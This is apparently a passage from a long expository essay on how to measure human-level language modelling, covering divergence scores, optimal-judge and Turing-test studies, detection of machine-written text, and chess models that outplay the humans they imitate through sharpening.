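The last column covers texts about the length of a novel. Even a model that slips once in 10,000 tokens, which barely worsens its predictions, would almost never write a whole novel without a slip.

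The example makes two assumptions that hurt the model's score. First, it assumes that a slip is permanent, whereas human writers reread their drafts and delete mistakes. A program that could do the same would do much better at the same slip rate. Second, it assumes that humans never make the slip, which is why the score is infinite. If humans make it once in 10,000 tokens and the model makes it once in 100, the model's divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ over 1,000 tokens falls from infinity to about 52 bits, and its $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is about 14 bits. But 52 bits is still more than the 33-bit limit for any one of eight billion people, so every one of them would score better than the model on that divergence at this length.

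Barnett explained the difference between short and long sequences by saying that a predictor can get most next characters right without much understanding of how the text hangs together. The post had made a similar point about capacity. A model that imitates human text has to learn everything that might help it guess the next token, including details that don't affect whether a reader finds the text coherent. A model trained only to write coherently could learn one reasonable way of continuing a text and ignore the rest. It would then write better than an imitator of the same size, though it would be worse at predicting human text.

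There is a little evidence that people do relatively better on words that need broad context. The LAMBADA dataset tests how well people or models guess single words of this kind. OpenAI gave a perplexity of 1 to 2 for humans on it, against 3 for GPT-3 without examples. However, as Shlegeris and colleagues point out, OpenAI cited no source for the human figure, which was probably an educated guess based on how the dataset was made.

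None of this makes people better at predicting whole articles. By the chain rule, a predictor that gives the tokens a higher total log-probability also gives the article a higher probability. Barnett objected that the comparison meant little, because a current model would give almost zero probability to nearly every real article, as a human would. Shah replied that this is true of any long sequence, including a long run of coin flips. A predictor that needs 3,700 bits for an ordinary article gives it a probability of about $10^{-1114}$. A second predictor that needed one more bit per token would be far worse, giving the same article a probability about $10^{301}$ times smaller, even though both probabilities are close to zero.

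A later comment in the thread suggested that "human-level performance" is best interpreted as a perplexity between that of human players and the lowest possible. This doesn't settle the matter, because the model with the slips has a perplexity only 1% above the lowest possible and would still make about ten inhuman slips in an average 1,000-token article.

### Writing the likeliest text

Barnett's claim about the expert's article sounds like something that must be true by definition, but it isn't. The population has the lowest possible divergence from $P$, and he was comparing log-probabilities. The two are related by

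$$\sum_x Q(x)\log_2 P(x)=-H(Q)-D(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the writer's own output. A writer can therefore improve this score either by staying closer to $P$ or by producing less varied text. People who write exactly as humans do have a divergence of zero, but they pay the full price for variety.

In the three-text world, people as a group average −1.485 bits, because they write A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A program that always writes A averages $\log_2 0.5$, or −1 bit, which is the highest possible average because A is the most likely text. The program therefore scores higher than people do on the measure that was supposed to show human superiority.

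| Writer | D(P‖Q) in bits | D(Q‖P) in bits | Average log-probability under P | Chance of matching a human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes as people in general do | 0 | 0 | −1.485 | 38% |
| Always writes A | infinite | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Writes A 70%, B 20%, C 10% | 0.13 | 0.12 | −1.28 | 43% |
| Picks A, B or C with equal probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.69 | 33% |
| Copies people but adds 3% gibberish | 0.04 | infinite | minus infinity | 37% |

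The program that always writes A is an extreme case of sharpening, or shifting probability towards the most likely outputs. Milder sharpening also raises the average, as the third row shows. A model could therefore beat a human expert on Barnett's score by writing very predictable articles, but only if they were coherent. Barnett was probably right about the models of 2022, but that does not follow from the definition.

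High probability is also a poor guide to quality. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most likely single sequence is 1,000 heads, which has a log-probability of −737 bits. A particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a log-probability of −971 bits, which makes it about $10^{70}$ times less likely. Yet nobody will ever see this coin land heads 1,000 times in a row. Almost every real sequence has close to 600 heads because there are so many such sequences, even though each one is rare.

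Text has the same property. The most likely single page on the web is probably an error message or something equally dull, since thousands of sites carry identical copies and no two people write the same essay. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 continue passages from the web. When they searched for continuations with very high probability under the model, they got bland, repetitive text. Human continuations had a lower probability, with many unexpected words among the predictable ones. The researchers suggested that this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

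The probabilities came from GPT-2 rather than $P$, so some of the repetition may reflect errors in the model. A perfect model would remove those errors but not the problem with the coin. A program that used the true distribution and always chose the most likely text would still write the same thing every time.

$P$ also measures how often people write something, and people often write clichés. An article better than anyone would ever write has a probability of zero under a human-defined target, just like an article with an inhuman slip. The slip example works unchanged if we replace each slip with an improvement. Suppose a model matches human writing except that, at every token, it has a 1% chance of making a choice so good that no human would make it. It would lose the same 14.5 bits when predicting 1,000 human tokens, and 99.996% of its own articles would have a probability of zero under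 $P$. This model and the one that makes mistakes would therefore get the same result on any score that depends only on $P$ and $Q$.

A human-defined target therefore doesn't prevent a model from writing better than humans, but it counts the improvement as an error.

### Counting matches

Shah proposed another way to measure how good people are at language modelling. The researchers would draw a real text from a dataset, ask a person to write one, and check whether the two were identical. After doing this many times, they would convert the rate of matches into a perplexity. Whole texts would almost never match, so he suggested giving the person a prompt and comparing continuations. He said that if the continuations were a single token long, this became the scheme used in the post.

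The chance of a match is $\sum_x P(x)Q(x)$. In the three-text world, a writer who samples from the human distribution matches a random human text with probability $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2$, or 38%. A writer who always chooses A matches 50% of the time. As with log-probability, the best strategy is always to produce the likeliest text, so sampling from the human distribution is not optimal.

Shah left open how to turn matches into a perplexity. The simplest way is to pool all the trials and divide one by the match rate. For the population, this gives 1/0.38, or 2.63, which is lower than the true minimum of 2.80. For the writer who always chooses A, it gives 2. By this measure, people would predict better than is theoretically possible, and a program with one text would predict better still.

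The alternative is to take each real text, ask for many human attempts at it, and find the share that match. The researchers would take the logarithm of each share before averaging over the real texts. This gives the ordinary cross-entropy. Under this score, the best strategy is to write as the population does, and always writing A is infinitely bad. However, the method requires a great many attempts. As in the cloze task, a rare word will usually get a share of zero, which here makes its estimated score infinite. For whole articles, nobody could collect enough attempts.

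The post's guessing game also differed from Shah's proposal because its players gave the token they considered most likely, whereas Shah wanted to sample what a person would write. In the three-text world, a player who knew the distribution would always guess A and score 50%, while one who wrote naturally might score 38%. The game still compared people and models fairly, because the models also gave their most likely token. Although a high score shows that a player knows the most common continuation, it is only weak evidence of how well they know the others.

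Shah's measure provides a source for a human's probabilities, which Barnett's argument left open. Shah said he couldn't see how else to get a distribution over texts from a person if Barnett rejected the method in the post. Counting what people write avoids having to ask them for probabilities. But it measures only the distribution of their own writing, and a person who would never write a certain word may still know that other people do.

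### Barnett's defences

Barnett gave two replies that don't depend on mixing up the scores. One was that people build language models to compete with humans at writing text, not at predicting the next character. If so, a test of writing is better evidence of what a model can replace than perplexity is. Shah said it was fair to claim that writing is what we care about, and objected only to calling it "language modeling".

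But the tennis analogy works against Barnett's target. A tennis robot reaches human level by winning points against humans. If points went instead to strokes that a human would be likely to play, a serve faster than any human's would count against the robot. A robot could surpass humans at tennis because the standard of success doesn't depend on how humans usually play. Barnett wanted writing judged in a similar way, yet his score compared each article with what humans would have written.

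His other reply was that the target could be the distribution of only the texts we want to model, such as books or one author's articles, rather than everything on the internet. This is a reasonable way to remove the spam and boilerplate that make $P$ a strange standard for writers. The texts we keep determine how much room this leaves for a model to do better than humans.

If we keep only Shah's articles, a program has no room to do better than the human, because the only person in the comparison is the one who defines the target. That example provoked his objection. Selecting texts by quality gives a different result. In the three-text world, suppose readers think B and C are good and A is worthless. The narrowed target $P'$ gives B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4. People in general still write A half the time, so their divergence $D(P'\,\|\,P)$ is 1 bit. A program that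 writes B and C in the right proportions has a divergence of zero, so it matches the target better than humanity as a whole.

Narrowing the target to expert articles would similarly let a model beat the average person, and even the whole population, but not the experts as a group, since they would now be the X in Shah's argument. An article better than any expert's would still have a probability of zero. Somebody would also have to select the good texts by a standard other than how often people write them.

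## Judges asked to tell model text from human text

In the exchange with Shah, Barnett first proposed that a model reaches human level when a judge can't reliably tell its long passages from human-written ones. Anyone can read an article and guess whether a person wrote it, without knowing its probability under the true distribution, which nobody can look up. Barnett liked this test because it covers whole texts, so a model that becomes incoherent after two pages will fail. He also thought a model would probably pass only by writing articles with a high probability under the true distribution.

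Shah doubted that he could pass the test himself. If the model has to imitate the whole internet, a human contestant should too, and a judge who learned over many rounds would come to recognise Shah's habits and the kinds of internet writing he mimics badly. He thought it more reasonable to ask when models would beat humans at this game, though he expected human judges to favour humans and model judges to favour models. He also pointed out that a text might fool every reader and still have a probability close to zero under the true distribution, because it contained something inhuman that they all missed.

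### The best possible judge

Some of these objections concern the limits of particular judges. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, removes those limits by imagining a judge who knows both distributions exactly. Suppose that half of the texts come from people, with distribution $P$, and half from a model, with distribution $Q$. On seeing a text $x$, the best judge names whichever source gives it the higher probability. The chance of being right is

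$$\frac12\sum_x \max\{P(x),Q(x)\}=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The first equation holds because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and each distribution adds up to 1. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no text in common. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it equivalently as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. The equal split matters because if 99% of the texts came from people, a judge could be right 99% of the time by always answering "human".

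A distance of 0.2 gives an accuracy of 60%. In the three-text world, people as a group write A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one person writes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.2. The judge does best by attributing every A to the person and every B and C to the population. This is right for 70% of the person's texts and 50% of the population's, or 60% overall.

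So this person already fails the test slightly, and fails it badly if the judge sees more texts. Suppose the judge gets 100 texts, all from the same source. About 50 will be As if the source is the population, and about 70 if it is the person. A judge who answers "the person" whenever there are more than 60 As will be right about 98% of the time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows more generally that if the sources differ at all, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. This supports Shah's first objection, because with enough text a judge can detect any difference, including the one between a single human and everyone else.

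Barnett had also said that there is a simple mathematical connection between predicting text and telling texts apart. One such connection is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,D(P\,\|\,Q)},$$

with the divergence in bits. A model that predicts human text almost perfectly must therefore be hard to detect, but "almost perfectly" is a very strict condition here. To guarantee that no judge exceeds 60% on a 1,000-token article, the divergence has to be below about 0.12 bits for the whole article, which takes roughly 3,700 bits to encode.

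The model that makes an inhuman slip at 1% of tokens has a divergence of 14.5 bits over such an article, so the inequality guarantees nothing. For this model, the total variation distance is the chance that a text contains a slip, which is 99.996%, and the best judge is almost never wrong. If the chance of a slip falls to one in 10,000 tokens, the best judge is right only 55% of the time on an article but still almost always right on a novel. Barnett wanted a test that would penalize failures that barely affect perplexity, and this test does so if the judge is good enough.

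Real judges don't know either distribution, and how close they come to the limit depends partly on experience. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online game in which people chatted with a partner and decided whether it was human. Players who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the machines. The same model might therefore pass this year and fail next year as judges gain experience. The players also judged real people to be human only 66% of the time, so a model that convinced every player would have scored far above real people.

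### Why the best score is a tie

The total variation distance does not measure which text is better. If a model departs from human writing by improving on it rather than by making mistakes, the best judge still detects it just as often. To pass the test, the model would have to leave out its improvements.

The best judge's accuracy is never below 50%, and it is exactly 50% only when the writer's distribution is $P$. So, as with the KL divergence, a model can at best tie with people in general, but it can beat one person. In the three-text world, the program that picks A, B and C with equal probability is at a distance of 0.17 from the population, so the best judge can identify it 58% of the time, compared with 60% for the person.

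Real judges, unlike the best possible judge, can also do worse than 50%, and a model's text can then seem more human than text written by people.

### Picked as the human 73% of the time

The best-known recent example is a version of the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first circulated in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator exchange written messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen. The interrogator knew that one was a machine and, after five minutes, had to decide which was the human.

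The main experiments included 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, according to La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial logró hacerse pasar por humana en una prueba clásica*. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. In one condition, GPT-4.5 and Llama were told to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture.

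UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that, with the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 56% of the time. Llama's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people it played against. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama, while ELIZA got 23% and GPT-4o 21%. In a separate version with 15-minute conversations, two models stayed above 50%.

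If GPT-4.5 had been indistinguishable from the people, it would have won half the time, whatever method the interrogators used to choose. It won much more often, so its conversations must have differed from theirs. The interrogators noticed the difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so reversing their answers would have identified the machine 73% of the time. By the formula above, the total variation distance between the two possible arrangements of the conversations, with the machine on the left or on the right, is therefore at least 0.46, apart from sampling error. Without the persona, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 64% of the time, so by this measure the persona brought it no closer to matching human conversation.

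The persona matched the interrogators' idea of a human. They paid more attention to tone, humour and casual expressions than to knowledge or logic, and Bergen said the models won because they made mistakes the way a person would. Real strangers apparently matched that idea less well. GPT-4.5 was superhuman on a measure defined by the interrogators' expectations, which was possible because those expectations don't match how people actually write.

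Detection software can make the same kind of mistake. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors relied partly on perplexity, which is lower for predictable text, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. Schnell concludes that there is no single distribution of human writing, and that being able to distinguish one group of writers from one model is little evidence that we can do the same for other groups and models.

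The interrogators had an advantage over Barnett's judge because they could ask questions. Schnell shows that the freedom to base each question on earlier answers can't lower the best possible accuracy and may raise it. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about student life on their own campus. But Barnett wanted to test coherence over long texts. A five-minute chat contains very little text, so GPT-4.5's success is weak evidence about whether it could have written an expert's article.

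### Imitating a named author

A judge who has a particular author's work can compare a text with it instead of relying on a vague idea of what humans are like. Shah points out that no model could beat him at writing his own articles, but a model could still beat everyone else at writing them.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared models with trained writers at this kind of imitation. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and asked them to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage. They then wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words, with no time limit, and earned $75 per excerpt.

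GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works, leaving out the passages that the writers were imitating.

The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people. They saw one human excerpt and one model excerpt without knowing which was which. They judged quality from that pair alone. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its voice.

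| Readers | Judged on | Odds ratio, instructions only | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | How often they chose the fine-tuned model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the model. The ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because they divide the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the human. If readers choose the model's excerpt 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the human's are about 0.35, so the ratio is about 8.

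Without fine-tuning, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers already preferred the models on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model on both questions. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the model's text in 62% afterwards. The 62% is a little higher than the 58% in the table, but both figures show experts preferring the fine-tuned model's text.

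The two sets of odds ratios cover different authors and models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole change. Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared results author by author, and for the median author, fine-tuning raised the model's share of choices by 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality. But each fine-tuned model supplied only one excerpt, so the result for any single author could depend on a passage that happened to be good.

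The style comparison was also somewhat unequal, because the model had trained on everything the author had published, while the writers' instructions included 20 excerpts. Writers with years to study one author might do better. The experiment therefore shows that a model can beat good imitators over a page or so, but not that it can beat every human except the author.

Nor did the model compete with the author. Competing on style would have been pointless, because the author's own passage was the standard. The definition of quality does allow a model to write a better page than the author, but the readers who judged quality never saw the original, so Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test whether any of the models had.

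### What still gives model text away

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the excerpts through two commercial AI detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. When the models had only the instructions, Pangram identified 97% of their excerpts and GPTZero 91%. After the models were fine-tuned, Pangram identified 3% and GPTZero none. Clichés seem to be part of the reason. Before fine-tuning, they accounted for 16% of the link between an excerpt looking machine-written and the trained readers liking it less, and afterwards they accounted for almost none of it.

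General readers chose the fine-tuned model as the better writer 70% of the time, so its writing was still distinguishable from the human writers' work, even though both detectors had become almost useless. Someone who knew this could always guess that the excerpt the reader preferred was the machine's and be right in 70% of those comparisons. Readers' preference for the model's text was part of the remaining difference between the sources, and it would lower the model's score on a test of indistinguishability.

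Other differences show up only across many texts. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, had Llama and Mistral models complete Wikipedia and news articles from their openings and answer questions from a forum for simple explanations, given the question titles. They compared the results with the human originals on reading level and several measures of sentence structure.

On most measures, the models' texts had a different average from the human ones, varied less, and included fewer extreme cases. The spread narrowed clearly on every measure except the depth of grammatical nesting in the forum answers. Some averages were close. Sentences in Llama 2's version of Wikipedia averaged 23.2 words, against 24.9 in the originals. But its articles were nearly twice as long, at 821 words against 442.

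Judges who see one text at a time, like most readers of the web, will miss a narrow spread in difficulty. An article of medium difficulty could easily come from a person or a model, and only an unusually simple or complex one gives the judge much evidence. But if a hundred articles from the same source are all of medium difficulty, the source is probably a model.

Sharpening would produce the same pattern, but Ju and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. They suggest the cause could be the extra training that developers give models after next-token prediction, for example to make them follow instructions. Most of the models in their experiments had received this training, so the results don't show how closely a model trained only on human text would match the originals.

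The missing extremes aren't necessarily a loss, since some of them are probably tangled sentences that a good editor would have cut. Avoiding them makes a model's text easier to read as well as easier to detect.

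## Chess models that outplay the people they imitate

Barnett's tennis analogy needs a standard of success that doesn't depend on how people usually play, and chess has one. We can compare a program's move with the moves people choose in the same position, much as we compare a model's text with human text, but we can also see whether the program wins. Its rating rises with each win and falls with each loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating, regardless of whether its moves look human.

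The two standards favour very different programs. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how well programs could predict the moves people played on Lichess, a chess site where about 85% of players are rated between 1000 and 2000. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, matched only 33% to 41% of the moves, depending on its version and the players' strength. The paper also introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks covering ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Most chess programs search possible continuations for a winning one, but Maia just outputs the move a person is most likely to play. It matched up to 53% of moves, and each network did best with players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting Maia look ahead, which normally makes a chess program stronger,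 lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Later versions of Maia predict human moves better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves on a set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. No predictor can get close to 100%, because people of the same strength play different moves in the same position.

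Maia was designed to play like people at a given level, but Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level it learned from. Lichess has listed the bot that learned from 1100-rated players at 1582 in slow games. The gap of nearly 500 points is only approximate, because Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of game. The Maia team's explanation is that playing this bot is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

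### Why the commonest move can beat every player

Suppose that in every position, each player has a 60% chance of choosing the right move and a 10% chance of choosing each of four wrong ones. The target distribution combines all the players' choices. A model that matches this distribution and samples from it is right 60% of the time, just as each player is. If it always plays the most common move instead, it is right every time, which makes it far better than any of the players, even though it has learned only what they tend to play.

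Always choosing the commonest move is the extreme form of sharpening. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, allows milder forms. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$Q_\tau(x)=\frac{Q(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{x'}Q(x')^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares the probabilities, so 0.6 becomes 0.36 and each 0.1 becomes 0.01. The right move then has a probability of 0.36/0.40, or 90%.

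Sharpening works here because the mistakes are spread across different moves. Suppose instead that 60% of choices are the same mistake, and that the right move is one of four moves chosen 10% of the time each. The probabilities are the same as before but belong to different moves, so a model that always plays the most common move is now always wrong.

| Temperature | Right, if 60% choose the right move | Right, if 60% share a mistake | Entropy of the model's moves (bits) |
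|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.08% | 0.04 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Real games contain both kinds of position. If the pool favours the right move in a share $s$ of positions and a shared mistake in the rest, a typical player is right with frequency $0.6s+0.1(1-s)$. The fully sharpened model is right with frequency $s$, which is higher whenever $s$ is above 20%. In this example, sharpening therefore does more harm than good only if the pool favours a shared mistake in more than 80% of positions, though a single one at a decisive moment can still lose a game.

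The sharpened model can find the right move even if players choose that move less than half the time. For example, two players might each play the right move 40% of the time and otherwise play a bad move, which is different for each player. Each player's most common move is a mistake, but in the pool the right move has 40% and the bad moves have 30% each, so the sharpened model always plays the right move.

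However, the sharpened model outplays every player only because each of them is sometimes wrong. If 60% of the players were always right and the other 40% always wrong, the pool would look the same and the model would still be right every time, but it would only tie with the best players.

Like Shah's proposal to count matches, scores for chess imitators can favour the sharpened model over an exact copy of the pool. *UniMaia* (2026) scores models on how often their top move matches the human's and how much probability they gave the human's move. In the first example, the copy would average 60% on the first score and 40% on the second, while the sharpened model would average 60% on both. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes a related criticism, that move accuracy misses the natural variability of human play.

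### Models with a rating cap

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether sharpening could lift a model above everyone it had learned from. They first proved that it can't happen without sharpening if each player contributes equally in every position. Let $f_i$ be the way player $i$ chooses moves, $\bar f$ the pool of all $k$ players, and $R$ the average quality of the moves. A model that samples from the pool plays each person's moves an equal share of the time, so

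$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the best player does at least as well as the model.

The researchers took about a billion Lichess games from 2023 and trained models only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had about 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of the games one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The models were rated by playing 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose own ratings came from games against Maia.

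At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the proof implies. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at all.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at where the improvement came from, using 100 games by the model with the lowest cap. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning after a move rose on average from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions it rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

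They suggest that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. A 1000-rated player may be much like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Moves did become less varied as the cap rose, but this could be measured only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames, because almost every middlegame position is unique. Variety can also fall because players agree on good moves more often, so the drop doesn't show that their remaining mistakes were shared.

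Another possible explanation is that 1500 is close to the limit for a model of this size that plays without a board, since the two successful models learned from different players but reached about the same rating. Training a larger model on the same capped games would help distinguish between the explanations. Either way, the first two models outplayed everyone they had learned from, and Maia's rating is rough independent evidence for the same effect.

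### Knowing whom to imitate

The proof above assumes that everyone contributes equally on every question, which is often untrue of writing. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions in their own field correctly and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 60%. Suppose also that the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal answers in the training data and the doctor wrote 80% of the medical ones. A model that samples from this data is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time in both fields, so it beats both experts overall without any sharpening.

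Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from skill denoising, in which scattered mistakes cancel out, and skill generalisation, in which the model combines what different people know to answer a question none of them could. For two experts, they prove that selection works only if the expert who is better on a question tends to write more of the answers to it. If the lawyer and the doctor wrote equally about both fields, the model would only match their 60%. If each wrote 80% of the answers in the other's field, the model would score 42%.

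The researchers tested all three mechanisms with simulated experts who wrote simple sentences about a large set of facts. The facts concerned fictional people and places, so a language model couldn't have learned them beforehand. In the denoising experiment, each expert believed the right answer for some facts and a random wrong answer for the rest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writing of 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right. The model got more than 80% right at a temperature of zero, but its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts at a temperature of 1.

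For the selection experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert different specialities. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own fields, and it was nearly perfect when there were enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew.

Generalisation was much harder. Each question joined two facts from different fields, and no expert knew both. For example, a question might ask for the capital of the country where a certain person was born. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the training sentences raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns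 the problem back into selection, because some expert knows each step.

The economist Tom Cunningham gives a simple model of such combinations in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. Suppose there are three hidden numbers, and every question asks for their total after changing some of the signs. If the numbers are 5, 2 and 1, the plain total is 8. Alice has seen this total and has also seen that 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. From the difference, she can work out that the second number is 2, but she can't separate the first from the third. Bob has seen the plain total and 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the only number he can work out is the third, which is 1. Neither can work out 5 − 2 − 1. A computer with both sets of records can start from 8 and subtract twice 2 and twice 1 to get the right answer, 2.

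In this model, a computer that learns from one person's complete records answers exactly as that person would. If the records are incomplete, it does worse than the person, on average, on the questions they leave out. If the person's answers contain random errors and the computer sees enough answers, it does better than the person. With several people, the result also depends on what they choose to write about. If Alice and Bob record guesses about everything, the computer may learn a blend of their beliefs and do worse than Alice on the questions she had seen answered, and worse than Bob on the ones he had. Cunningham gives astrology as a real case where the people who write most are not the most reliable.

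By his strictest standard, a machine is superhuman only if it beats whoever is best on each question. Sharpening can lift a model above the best single person, as it apparently did for the chess models and the players in their training data. But it can't meet the strictest standard on questions where people choose from a list of options, because it favors the most common answer, which somebody in the pool must have chosen. Zhang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Combining facts could meet the strictest standard, as in the example with three numbers, but the evidence for this from language models is weaker.

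A single network can also play at a requested skill level. Maia-2 learned from players of many strengths and takes the desired rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, whatever the rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

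In these positions, the network could already find the best move at its highest setting, and the researchers retrained it on those moves. The result shows that the network retained the relevant knowledge while imitating weak players, but not that it could play better than the strongest players it had learned from. The models in *Transcendence*, by contrast, were never trained on games by players above their caps.

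### From moves to sentences

A forum post called *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* applies the argument about pooling to writing. Its starting example is a 1906 fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The post argues that a language model can remove noise from its training text in the same way. It treats as noise the gap in likelihood between the word a writer used and the most likely word, and says that a well-trained model can write with much less of it.

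This is plausible for some errors. Most writers spell a given word correctly, and the rest often misspell it in different ways. Omitted words and wrong digits also usually vary from writer to writer. Other errors are shared, such as popular myths and famous lines that most people misquote in the same way. One commenter on the post objected that such bias might explain most human error, leaving little noise to remove. Abreu and colleagues likewise say that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, and for that reason don't rely on denoising alone.

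Much of the variation in writing isn't error. Suppose that 60% of writers end a sentence in one way and the rest are split evenly among four other endings, and that all five are good. The probabilities are the same as in the chess example, but always choosing the most common ending now gains nothing and loses four good alternatives. If one of those four is much better than the rest, sharpening removes the best ending. Commenters on the post objected that the supposed noise might sometimes be creativity, and one mentioned a popular blogger who tries to make each sentence as surprising as possible. You can't tell from the probabilities alone whether an unusual choice is a blunder or an inspiration, though in chess the result of the game eventually helps.

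Sharpening can also remove errors that come from the model rather than from people. If the earlier model makes an inhuman slip at 1% of tokens, and the other 99% of the probability always belongs to one acceptable token, then a temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance of a slip to about one in 9,800. The share of 1,000-token articles without a slip rises from 0.004% to 90%. Sharpening helps less when a writer has more acceptable options, because the probability of each option is then closer to that of the slip. If ten acceptable tokens shared the 99% equally, only 36% of the articles would have no slip at the same temperature.

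Choosing the most common token at each step also differs from a vote when the text is long, because it does not necessarily produce the most common text. Suppose 60% of writers start an article with the same opening and then split evenly among five continuations, while the other 40% all write the same article with a different opening. A program that picks the most likely opening and then the most likely continuation will write an article that only 12% of writers wrote, instead of the one that 40% wrote.

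Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models of up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models scored higher at lower temperatures. But these questions have short answers that are right or wrong, so answering them is more like choosing a chess move than writing an essay. The researchers also did not compare the models with the best of the people whose text the models had learned from.

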